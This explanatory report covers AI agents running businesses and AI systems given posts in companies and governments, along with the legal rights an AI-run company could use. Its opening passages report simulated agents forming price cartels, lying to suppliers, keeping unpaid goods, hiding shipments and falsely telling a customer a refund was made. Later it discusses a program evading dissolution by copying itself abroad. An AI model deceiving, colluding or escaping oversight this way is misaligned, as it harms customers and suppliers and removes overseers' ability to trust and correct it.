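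Opus 5 went further than its rivals, proposing or joining price cartels in all six of its arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same tests, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also became a wholesaler, offered its competitors discounts if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. It planned a second machine although its job was to run one. This was a very small attempt by an agent to gain economic power that nobody had offered it, made only because a second machine would have earned more money.

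Agents lied to suppliers more often than to customers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's price list. In another run, it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 adopted a policy of hiding duplicate shipments and saved the policy in its notes, where it would find it again later.

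The table sets average balances over five or six runs beside the conduct that Andon Labs reported.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Price cartels in every arena game; ignored valid refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
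| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Told a customer it had made a refund when it had not; tried to coordinate prices |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The most profitable model didn't lie, so an agent evidently doesn't need to be dishonest to do well at this task. This slightly eases the worry that competition will favour the worst-behaved software, as it might in Critch's production web. But honesty may still lower a given model's profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. The improvement in behaviour did not last. In separate business simulations mentioned in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

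The samples are small, and chance alone could reverse the order of Opus 5 and Grok 4.7, since the average for Opus 5 has a margin of error of about $2,100 either way. A single email also doesn't show how often a model lies. Andon Labs itself accepts that the test yields individual observations more than a reliable ranking of which models people can trust.

A more basic objection is that the agents know they are in a simulation. Bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a dishonest person, and an agent that cheats imaginary suppliers may be playing the game as it understands it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business. Petersson replies that people can generally tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models can. He is right that the burden of proof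 should fall on whoever wants to put such an agent in charge of purchasing. But the rates of misconduct probably won't carry over to real trade, because a real wholesaler can call the rival who supposedly offered a lower price, and competition authorities sometimes impose fines, which the simulated management does not.

### Shops with real customers

Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna, is a harder test than an office fridge because it has to sell to strangers. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), or about $250 a day before stock and wages. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the early loss at about $13,000. Luna calculated that the shop needed to make around $500 a day to break even. It had ordered too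 many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the weekend rush. It corrected the scheduling after talking to the staff.

The shop doesn't seem to have recovered by September, when a reporter from the local news site SFGate visited. According to Slashdot's headline about the visit, the shop had no customers and was losing money fast. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, the local journalist Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. Backlund and Petersson say that they are not trying to make a profit and want to see where the agent fails. If that is their aim, the losses are less embarrassing for them, but it is also harder to say what would count as failure.

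The losses are weak evidence that AI can't run a shop. Many new gift shops lose money, and a person selling candles and books at that rent might have lost just as much. A fair trial would give a human manager the same budget and a similar shop nearby, then compare the two after a year. It would also record every time a human helped the agent. Without that record, a profit would be weak evidence that AI can run a shop, because the staff might deserve the credit.

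Luna's most serious decision so far came in August, when it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had written the shop's attendance policy but had forgotten it, and needed a reminder before it acted. An agent that forgets its rules can unintentionally treat workers differently, and whoever reminds it has some influence over the result. Andon Labs, as the legal employer, could also have kept the worker on. The dismissal was still a level 2 decision, even though it looks like an exercise of power by an AI.

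Job applicants had less protection, because Luna did not always tell them that it was an AI. One applicant apologised for not being able to see her interviewer's face and suggested that the camera was off. Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. She found out only because she mentioned the camera. A rule requiring the agent to disclose that it is an AI at the start would protect applicants better.

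Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm under another agent, Mona, in spring 2026. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) says that Mona received a lease, a budget and full operational authority. That description would put the café near level 3, but level 2 is more likely because Andon Labs signed the lease and could presumably take the café back. The boom in the headline came after only two weeks, which is too soon to show whether the many people who will buy one coffee from an AI out of curiosity will become the regular customers a café needs.

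All these businesses are small enough for their backers to write off. An agent with $100,000 can't buy a competitor, lobby a parliament or hire a law firm to fight its own closure, so the trials have never tested what happens when an AI-run company is richer than the people who might want to stop it. The trials have also been short. Andon Market, which has a three-year lease, should eventually provide better evidence if Andon Labs keeps the shop open that long, and other researchers are building tests of long-term management, such as *CEO-Bench* (2026).

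### Companies made up of many agents

Running a large company would take many agents, and there is much less evidence about whether they can work together than about whether one can run a shop. The second phase of Project Vend tested this on a very small scale. Adding a chief executive did little good, but adding an agent to design and sell T-shirts, hats and other custom goods worked better. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work between that agent and Claudius. The agents in the journalist Evan Ratliff's HurumoAI also had separate jobs, but they still ran up a bill planning an imaginary staff outing. Separate jobs are evidently not enough if none of the agents can tell when a conversation has stopped being useful.

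In the arena, where agents had opposing interests, they agreed on prices by email almost as soon as they met, then undercut each other by a cent. Human cartels fall apart in the same way. This is some evidence against the fear that AI-run companies would automatically band together against everyone else, although agents that shared a goal would have less reason to cheat.

Agents that can together complete a task with a clear end, such as getting a batch of T-shirts to customers, might still be unable to run an institution. A company or a ministry has to pay its staff every month, settle their disputes and keep the trust of people who are free to leave.

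## AI systems given posts in companies and governments

Companies began giving AI systems seats and titles more than ten years ago, long before any software could run a shop. Political parties and governments followed. In most of these cases a human could ignore the system's output, and the post had little or no legal standing. Over the same period, banks, employers and benefits offices used software to make millions of decisions without giving it a title.

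### Seats on company boards

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong firm that invests in biotechnology, announced that it had put a program called VITAL on its board. VITAL looked for patterns in data about clinical trials, patents and earlier funding rounds, and recommended which young companies to back. The firm claimed the program would have an equal vote on investments. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, told the BBC that the appointment looked like publicity hype.

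Hong Kong law lets a private company appoint other companies as directors, as long as at least one director is human. VITAL was neither a human nor a company, so legally it could be at most an observer. But Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later said that the human directors had agreed not to make any investment that VITAL did not support. This gave the program a veto, which is more power than a single director has, since a director can be outvoted. However, the directors could have dropped the agreement at any meeting, and they still chose among the investments that VITAL supported. The case probably supports a rating of at most Level 2 on the control scale, where AI decides and a human reviews.

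In August 2022 NetDragon, a Chinese maker of online games, named Tang Yu, which it called an AI-powered virtual humanoid robot, the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said that Tang Yu would speed up routine work, supply data for daily decisions and help to manage risk. Most of this is advice or office administration. Chinese company law bars people without full civil capacity from senior management, so a program probably can't legally hold such a post, and NetDragon's human chairman and directors kept their powers. Press reports later pointed out that the company's shares had beaten the Hong Kong market since the appointment, but that doesn't show who made the decisions. Placing Tang Yu at level 1 or 2 is a guess without a record of what it decided and how often a manager reversed it.

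In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, which controls the state's stakes in oil, uranium and railways, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. SKAI had been trained on the fund's internal documents going back to 2008. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for individuals, so SKAI's vote probably rests on the fund's own rules and would be open to challenge if it ever decided a board resolution.

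SKAI's vote would seldom change the result, because on a board of nine, one member's vote is decisive only when the other eight split evenly. SKAI could have much more influence through the papers that directors read before they vote. A human director who joined last year can't remember what the fund paid for a railway contract in 2011, and may have to rely on the system's answer. If the directors came to rely on its summaries, SKAI could shape every decision without losing a vote, even if it had no seat. For now the humans can outvote it and the state can remove it, which puts the board at level 1 or 2.

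In February 2024, International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made a system called Aiden Insight a non-voting observer on its board. This avoids the legal problem and describes the system's role accurately. Luna has no seat on any board, but it makes more decisions about its San Francisco gift shop than Tang Yu has been shown to make at NetDragon.

### Albania's AI minister

The best-documented government appointment is in Albania. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella, Albanian for "sun", would become minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. According to Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), Diella was to assess every bid independently. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". The Greek news site Reporter.gr reported that Diella would manage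 and award all public tenders, and that the government had given no details of human oversight. A system that managed and awarded all tenders, with officials only signing the results, would be at level 3.

Before Diella was named a minister, it was a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's website for public services. The national information agency, AKSHI, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and launched it in January 2025. Parliament approved Rama's cabinet on 18 September 2025. Members watched a recorded video in which an avatar in traditional dress said it had no personal ambitions or interests. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) found that a year after the appointment, Diella had no staff, budget or building, and nobody had named a person legally responsible for its decisions.

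Diella's post had little legal basis. Two presidential decrees, one appointing Rama and the other his cabinet, gave the prime minister responsibility for setting up and running a "virtual minister", but neither appointed Diella to anything. Rama therefore had formal control from the start, and he later played down Diella's announced role. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* quotes him as saying that he was not delegating final decisions to Diella, only the fast processing of data. Opposition politicians had asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer.

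Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. According to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025), they argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, which they said was a matter for parliament. They also argued that Diella did not meet the constitutional requirements for a minister.

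The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons a month later. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) explains that the court did not rule on the merits. The disputed passages were addressed only to the prime minister and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them as it would a law. This group of members also could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not shown that anyone had infringed their own powers.

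The judges nevertheless described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found nothing in the decrees that made it a member of the cabinet. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes them as adding that the rules on who may be a minister do not apply to Diella. The government thus kept Diella because, in the court's view, the platform had never legally been a minister.

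Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case on its merits, since a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the cabinet and the administration work, and so was more than a matter of image. They have a point, because citizens who hear that a minister has assessed a bid may reasonably believe that somebody answers for it. The majority's reasoning lets a government maintain that impression while denying that it has legal meaning.

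The majority did set limits on any future use of AI by the state. Software cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and responsibility stays with the official or body that holds the power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists further conditions, including a clear legal framework, human supervision and a way to suspend the system if someone tampers with its data. These conditions would stop a government from formally putting Diella in charge of tenders. They would be less effective against an official who signed whatever Diella recommended, because a court would have to find out how carefully the official had read the file.

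A year after the appointment, Diella had no tenders to decide. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. ABC Color reported that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

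The role became clearer in November 2026, when the government presented a new system of centralised purchasing. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that bidders don't have to gather the same papers again. A second system, Gjoni, will work on specific procurement processes. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, calls it a virtual assistant, a less senior title than Diella's. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes Rama as saying that people would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

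The role announced for Diella in 2025 belonged at level 3. The role planned in 2026 is mostly level 1, although a risk score can become decisive if officials never award a contract to a company with a bad score. Diella's high-volume work is the work it did before its promotion. According to a video message in its voice, reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, it has had more than three million interactions with citizens and helped issue over 160,000 documents. These figures come from the government and measure use of a website, not power over contracts.

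The people who run Diella may matter more than the system itself. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The agency's director and deputy director face charges, and investigators have frozen more than €40 million in assets. The alleged scheme did not include the tenders for Diella's development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing.

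Rama's case for Diella was that software has no friends and accepts no favours, but somebody still has to decide how it scores bids. Suppose Diella gave up to 30 points for experience, and an employee at AKSHI changed the definition of experience so that only one company qualified. Diella would apply the definition impartially to every bid, and that company would win. The employee would effectively control who got the contract, and Diella's position as minister would make this harder to see. Albania's decision to let losing bidders inspect the process by hand is probably a better safeguard than Diella's lack of personal ties, provided they can also inspect the scoring rules.

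### Candidates and party leaders

AI candidates need a human whose name can go on the ballot. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda stood for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI set policy and using posters that showed a robot. He came third with about 4,000 votes. The AI had no legal role in the election, and if Matsuda had won, voters could not have made him follow its advice.

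Victor Miller made a stronger promise when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. He ran on behalf of VIC, a chatbot he had built on OpenAI's technology, and said that VIC would make the decisions while he performed the ceremonies and signed the papers. This would have been level 3 by design. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter can hold office, and local officials put Miller on the ballot under his own name. OpenAI cut off VIC during the campaign for breaking its rules on political campaigning, though Miller continued with another account. The company could presumably also have cut off VIC after an election win. Miller won 327 votes, about 3% of the total.

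"AI Steve" stood in Brighton Pavilion in the British general election of July 2024, but the person nominated was Steve Endacott, a businessman. He planned for the software to talk to constituents at any hour and collect their ideas. A panel of local people would score the ideas, and he would vote in Parliament as the panel wished. This was level 1 despite the name, because AI would have organised the consultation but people would have made the decisions. Endacott got 179 votes and finished last.

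The Japanese party Path to Rebirth announced in September 2025 that its next leader would be an AI. Its founder had resigned after the party won no seats in either of its two elections that year. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who won the contest to replace him, became the formal head and said he would act as the AI's assistant. The AI would help distribute resources among members but would not dictate their political activities. It had little to control because the party held no seats, and Okumura could overrule it at any time.

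A few hundred votes for an unknown candidate with a joke name are weak evidence of whether people would accept AI in office. The candidacies are better evidence about the law. In every case, officials or party rules required a human candidate, and one stood. That person's promise to obey a machine was treated as a private matter. An elected official who kept such a promise could give an AI effective control without any change in statute, and this would be hard to prove.

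### Drafting laws

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most countries in giving AI a role in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is meant to link federal and local laws with court judgments, government services and economic data. Software will then track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In June 2025 the country's vice-president, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies.

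Both roles are formally level 1 because humans still approve the laws. But whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because a long bill is hard to rewrite in a short time. Choosing which laws to amend is also a power. If software proposes 200 amendments a month and ministers have time to discuss only 20, the other 180 will pass unread or not pass at all, so the system's ranking of them will affect what the government does.

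Most parliaments have opposition members who look for faults in a bill because they want the government to fail. The United Arab Emirates has no political parties and an assembly that mainly advises, so fewer people have both a reason and the power to stop a bad draft. AI lawmaking may therefore advance fastest where its mistakes are hardest to correct. But the Emirati government can reverse a policy quickly if its leaders dislike the results, while a democracy might need a new majority to do so.

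In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text without telling his colleagues where it came from. All 36 members of the council approved it, and Rosário disclosed ChatGPT's role only after it became law. The councillors could have amended or rejected the text, but they didn't know there was anything unusual to check.

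### Decisions delegated without a title

Some of the clearest figures come from lending. Upstart, an American company that assesses borrowers for banks, told investors that it had fully automated about 91% of its loans in late 2024, meaning that nobody at the company was involved from the first rate request to the payment of the loan. The banks set the limits within which the software lends and can change them. Newspapers have not described the software as a banker, but its decisions on individual applicants are at level 3.

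In Germany, a credit agency called SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under EU data-protection law when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Banks had refused loans in almost all cases where the score was low. The judges thus considered who decided in practice, even though the bank had formal control. The Albanian court had less reason to do so, since Diella had not yet decided anything.

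Hiring figures are harder to interpret. *Hidden Workers* (2021), a study from Harvard Business School and Accenture, found that more than 90% of the employers it surveyed used software to filter or rank candidates. Most also admitted that the filters rejected qualified people. Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, is being sued for discrimination in the United States. It stated in the case that employers using its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Derek Mobley, who brought the case, says he received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies that its software makes the decisions. The total doesn't show how many of the rejected applications a person read, which would settle whether the employers were at level 2 or 3.

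The best evidence of harm comes from public benefits. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The method divided a person's yearly income, taken from tax records, evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The method would assume she had earned A$500 every fortnight, including those for which she had truthfully reported no income, and would tell her to repay benefits. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

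Staff had previously checked such discrepancies, often with employers, before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the software wrong. Australian social security law already allowed a computer program to make decisions, which legally count as decisions of the department's secretary. The secretary therefore had formal control whether or not anyone had looked at the student's file.

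Michigan had a similar experience with a system called MiDAS, which accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. When the state reviewed some 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone, it found that 93% involved no fraud. Neither system was meaningfully intelligent, and Robodebt relied on simple division. Evidently, even a program with little capability can reach level 3 if officials stop checking it. In both cases, people took back control through courts, journalists and inquiries, but only after thousands had paid money they didn't owe.

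Procurement, the job that Diella was supposed to do, has been partly automated elsewhere. In a trial that began in 2021, the retailer Walmart let a chatbot from the company Pactum negotiate with 89 suppliers. According to *Harvard Business Review* (2022), the chatbot reached deals with 64% of them, in 11 days on average, and saved 1.5%. Walmart's managers set the limits in advance and chose small suppliers that nobody had time to negotiate with. In Brazil, public auditors have for years used a program named Alice to scan tender documents for signs of fraud. Alice only warns the auditors, who then decide what to do, so it is at level 1, like the role now planned for Diella.

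Some of the most consequential delegation may be happening inside the companies that build AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, so level 2 fits it best. Claude has no post at Anthropic, but the work it leads helps shape later versions of Claude.

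The figure needs some caution because Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to make the ratings. It also measures a share of the work rather than of the important decisions, and one person's choice of which model to train may matter more than a hundred experiments that Claude leads. The figure isn't comparable with Upstart's 91%, which counts loans that no employee touched. Each of those loans was a narrow decision under rules that people wrote, while Anthropic counts broader work that people still watch.

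The speed of the change is more worrying than the level. If the total amount of work and the number of supervisors had stayed the same, each supervisor would have had at least 26 times as much AI-led work to check in August as in February. Supervisors might keep up by using better tools or by reading less carefully, and the published percentage would be the same either way. Less careful reading could move a company from level 2 to level 3 without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic could help outsiders tell which is happening by reporting how often supervisors reject or substantially change what Claude proposes.

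The table compares the announced posts with some of the systems that had no title. The levels are estimates and refer to what each system did, not to what its backers promised.

| System | Title | Who could overrule it | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL, 2014 | Board member | The human directors | 1–2 |
| Tang Yu, 2022 | Rotating chief executive | NetDragon's chairman and directors | 1–2 |
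| SKAI, 2025 | Voting board member | The other directors and the state | 1–2 |
| Diella, 2025 | Minister of state | The prime minister | No tender role in its first year; 1 planned |
| Path to Rebirth's AI, 2025 | Party leader | Its human head | 1 |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | None | Officials and courts, but few officials checked | 3 |
| Upstart's lending software, 2024 | None | The banks, by changing their limits | 3 for most single loans |
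| Claude at Anthropic, 2026 | None | Its supervisors | 2 |

### Which cases become known

Organisations that give software a title nearly always want publicity for it. Deep Knowledge Ventures was a small investor little known outside its field, and VITAL brought it coverage around the world. NetDragon was promoting its vision of virtual worlds at the time, and Rama was trying to convince the European Union that Albania could control corruption. This doesn't prove that their systems were useless, but it means that any list of such appointments will consist mostly of organisations that had something to gain from announcing them.

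The public learned about quieter cases such as Robodebt and MiDAS because the systems hurt many people, who complained, sued and talked to reporters. A program that approved benefits accurately for ten years would attract no lawsuit and probably no article. People who relied on news reports would therefore see many appointments made for show and many failures, and would underestimate how much ordinary delegation goes well. They would also miss harm that victims can't detect, such as when a filter rejects someone's job application for a foolish reason.

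A single case can refute a general claim. Robodebt refutes the idea that a government keeps effective control as long as a named official holds the power, and Diella refutes the idea that a ministerial title gives an AI system authority over anything. A case can also show which human had a veto and whether they used it. But a collection of such cases can't show how common something is. Nobody can work out from VITAL, Tang Yu and SKAI what share of boards follow software's advice, because the boards that do so quietly are missing from the list.

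Public registers of government algorithms would help, since officials would have to record systems whether or not they were newsworthy. The Netherlands has had one since 2022. In February 2024 the British government said that central departments would have to publish records of the algorithms they used, but in November The Guardian found that no department had registered a system since. A complete register would usually list what each system is for and who is responsible for it. To place a system on the control scale, the register would also need to record how many of its recommendations officials had seen, how long they had spent on them and how many they had refused.

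## Rights an AI could use through a company or state

An AI system in full control of a company could use every right the company has, even if the system were still property and had no rights of its own. According to LoPucki, in the United States these would include the rights to own property, make contracts, have a lawyer, speak freely and spend money on political campaigns, as well as rights to privacy, protection from unreasonable searches and equal treatment under the law.

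Under American agency law, a program's orders bind the company because the program counts as the company's tool. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law, qualifies this rule with the words "at present", so it could change. For now, a company can sue a human manager who breaches her legal duty by diverting its money, but a program owes no such duty and has no money to pay damages.

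### The ordinary rights of a company

Quayside, the imaginary storage company with no human owner, could own servers, cash, land and even the program that runs it. A stranger who broke into its computers to switch the program off would therefore probably be committing a crime, even with good motives.

Quayside could make contracts and sue customers who didn't pay. A company can appear in US federal courts only through a licensed lawyer, so the program would need at least one lawyer willing to take its instructions. LoPucki expects that hired people would also open bank accounts, interview applicants and meet customers. Many people would presumably do this for a salary, as people already work for employers they have never met.

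LoPucki thinks this access to ordinary business makes a company especially useful to a program. A program without one could encrypt people's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it would struggle to use the money to lease an office. It could invent a human identity, but that is fraud and might be discovered. Forming a company is legal, and when LoPucki was writing, it cost as little as $70 in some places. Quayside could also form a subsidiary for each risky line of business, and each would normally be liable only for its own debts.

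Companies can also last indefinitely. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, points out that an AI-run company would never have to split its wealth among heirs. At 5% growth a year, $1 million left unspent becomes about $81 million in 90 years. If a family had the same fortune and each heir left their share to two children every 30 years, it would by then be divided among eight people, about $10 million each. But some family trusts and charitable foundations also last indefinitely, and most companies fail or get bought long before they are 90.

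### Damages, fines and prison

Quayside would have duties too. If it broke a contract or injured somebody, it would owe damages. If it committed a crime, a court could fine it, and the state could dissolve it. Damages and fines come out of the company's assets, so they deter an AI system only if it has a reason to keep the money. A program built to maximise profit would have that reason, but it might treat fines as a business expense. If selling customers' files would earn $1 million and carry a 10% chance of a $5 million fine, the expected fine would be $500,000, so a program that counted only money would go ahead. A human manager might still refuse, because she could go to prison.

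Quayside has nobody to imprison, but police could arrest people who knowingly helped it, and a founder who set the program up to commit crimes. If she had only told it to maximise returns, LoPucki thinks prosecutors might be unable to prove that she intended a particular crime, and might have to settle for a lesser charge of recklessness. Convicting the company could also be hard, because American courts usually look for a company's criminal intent in the mind of a human employee or agent. Delaware's draft bill would make conviction easier by presuming that an AI agent intended its acts. Under German law, shareholders who deliberately or through gross negligence let a person who cannot legally be a director run their company must compensate the company for damage that person causes by breaching his or her duties. A court would have to decide whether this rule covers software.

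Dissolution is the harshest penalty for a company, but a program that controls one could prepare for it by running copies in several countries. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90% chance of banning such companies. If the program had a copy in each, on average one would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of a ban in all of them would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But governments imitate each other, especially after a scandal, so the chance would probably be higher.

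### Citizens United and Hobby Lobby

Two US Supreme Court decisions have done much to shape the argument over companies' constitutional rights. In the first, Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on television during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts within 30 days of a primary. The court struck down the ban by five votes to four, holding that the government cannot forbid a corporation's independent political spending, meaning spending that it does not coordinate with a candidate (*Citizens United v. FEC*, 2010, reproduced by Justia). The decision left in place the ban on direct corporate contributions to federal candidates, so Yampolskiy overstates the danger when he writes that companies can give candidates unlimited amounts.

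Part of the majority's reasoning depends on the people behind the company. The majority said the government may not punish "citizens, or associations of citizens" for political speech, and a company with no members is not an association of citizens. But the majority also argued that the worth of speech does not depend on its source and that voters are entitled to hear it. Such a company could use the second argument, because voters might learn something from its advertisements no matter who wrote them.

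Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but relied on the rights of the people in a corporation. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Handout I* reprints his argument that the Bill of Rights sets out the rights of individual men and women, "not, for example, of trees or polar bears", and that individuals may speak through an association. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, replied that corporations have no consciences, beliefs or desires. He asked who speaks when a company pays for an advertisement, since customers and employees typically have no say and shareholders are usually far from the decision. He thought the officers or directors perhaps had the best claim to be the speaker. A company run entirely by software might have no officers or directors.

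The second case, *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, concerned religion. A federal rule required employers' health insurance to cover 20 methods of contraception. The Green family, who owned the Hobby Lobby chain of about 500 craft shops, objected to four of them on religious grounds. Leaving those four out would have cost the business close to $475 million a year. The U.S. Supreme Court (2014) ruled for the company under a statute, the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, without deciding what the Constitution required. Congress could therefore reverse the result with an ordinary law, whereas reversing *Citizens United* would take a constitutional amendment or a new ruling by the court.

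The *Hobby Lobby* majority noted that the word "person" in federal statutes normally includes corporations, so it would cover Quayside. But the majority also said that the law treats companies as persons to protect human beings, and that companies without the people who own, run and work for them "cannot do anything at all". That last claim is weaker now that software can order stock and answer a company's email. The reasoning still makes the case a poor precedent for an ownerless company, which would have to show whose religion the law had burdened. But if the Greens put an AI system in charge of their shops, their own beliefs would be as much at stake as before.

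### Constitutional rights for a company with no people

The best argument for extending these rights is that they often protect people outside the company. In *Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court said that protecting companies from searches protects the privacy of employees and others associated with them. If police copied every file on Quayside's servers without a warrant, its customers would suffer the harm. On speech, Ortiz (2012) argues in *Recovering the Individual* that American doctrine has largely stopped protecting individual speakers and now protects social processes. On that view, an AI-run company's advertisement would deserve protection for what it adds to public debate. A government that could silence any company "run by AI" might also abuse that power by applying the label to a newspaper that used a lot of software.

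The argument against protecting such speech is that silencing an opinion nobody holds wrongs no speaker. *Citizens United and the Paradox of “Corporate Speech”* criticizes the roughly 180 pages of opinions in *Citizens United* for saying very little about what speech is. Justice Amy Coney Barrett came closer to the problem in a 2024 social media case, when she asked whether a human being has made a protected choice if a platform's owners leave an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful.

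American law already bars foreign citizens who are not permanent residents from spending money on elections. A federal court upheld this rule in 2011, reasoning that they are outside the political community, and the Supreme Court affirmed the decision. A judge could take the same view of an AI system. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the principle that the source of speech doesn't matter, but *Citizens United* expressly left the question of foreign influence open.

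Courts would probably protect an ownerless company's property and its customers' files, and reject any claim that it had a religion. They could rule either way on whether it had a right to spend money on politics. Of these rights, that one may matter most for control, because a company that can influence elections can influence the laws that restrain it.

Some states are trying to limit all corporate political spending, which would include spending by AI-run companies. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) became law in May. From July 2027, it will redefine corporations to rule out election spending (Kelleher (2026), in *New Hawaii law targets corporate influence in politics after Citizens United ruling*). Montana put a similar measure to voters on 3 November 2026 (Osmonbekov (2026), in *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*).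 Jon Tester, a former senator who supports the Montana measure, argues that *Citizens United* concerned corporations that already had the power to spend, and never held that a state must grant that power (Tester (2026), in *Montana's plan to curb election spending*).

The *Citizens United* majority also endorsed the view that a state cannot make companies give up free speech in exchange for advantages such as limited liability, which weakens Tester's argument. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hawaii Corporate Political Donation Ban Draws Challenge* (2026), the Grassroot Institute of Hawaii sued over the Hawaiian law in June. If courts uphold such laws, officials won't need to find out whether software controls a company before stopping its political spending. If courts strike them down, a legislature could still try a ban that applied only to companies no human controls. That ban would restrict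 the speech of far fewer people, but officials would have to prove that no human was in control.

### Companies under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights covers companies more explicitly than the US Constitution does. A "non-governmental organisation" can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, and the convention's first protocol protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". The court treats a company as separate from its shareholders, and since a 1995 case about a Greek brewery it has rarely let shareholders claim for harm done to the company. An ownerless company might therefore be able to use the European system fairly easily, as long as somebody could show authority to act for it.

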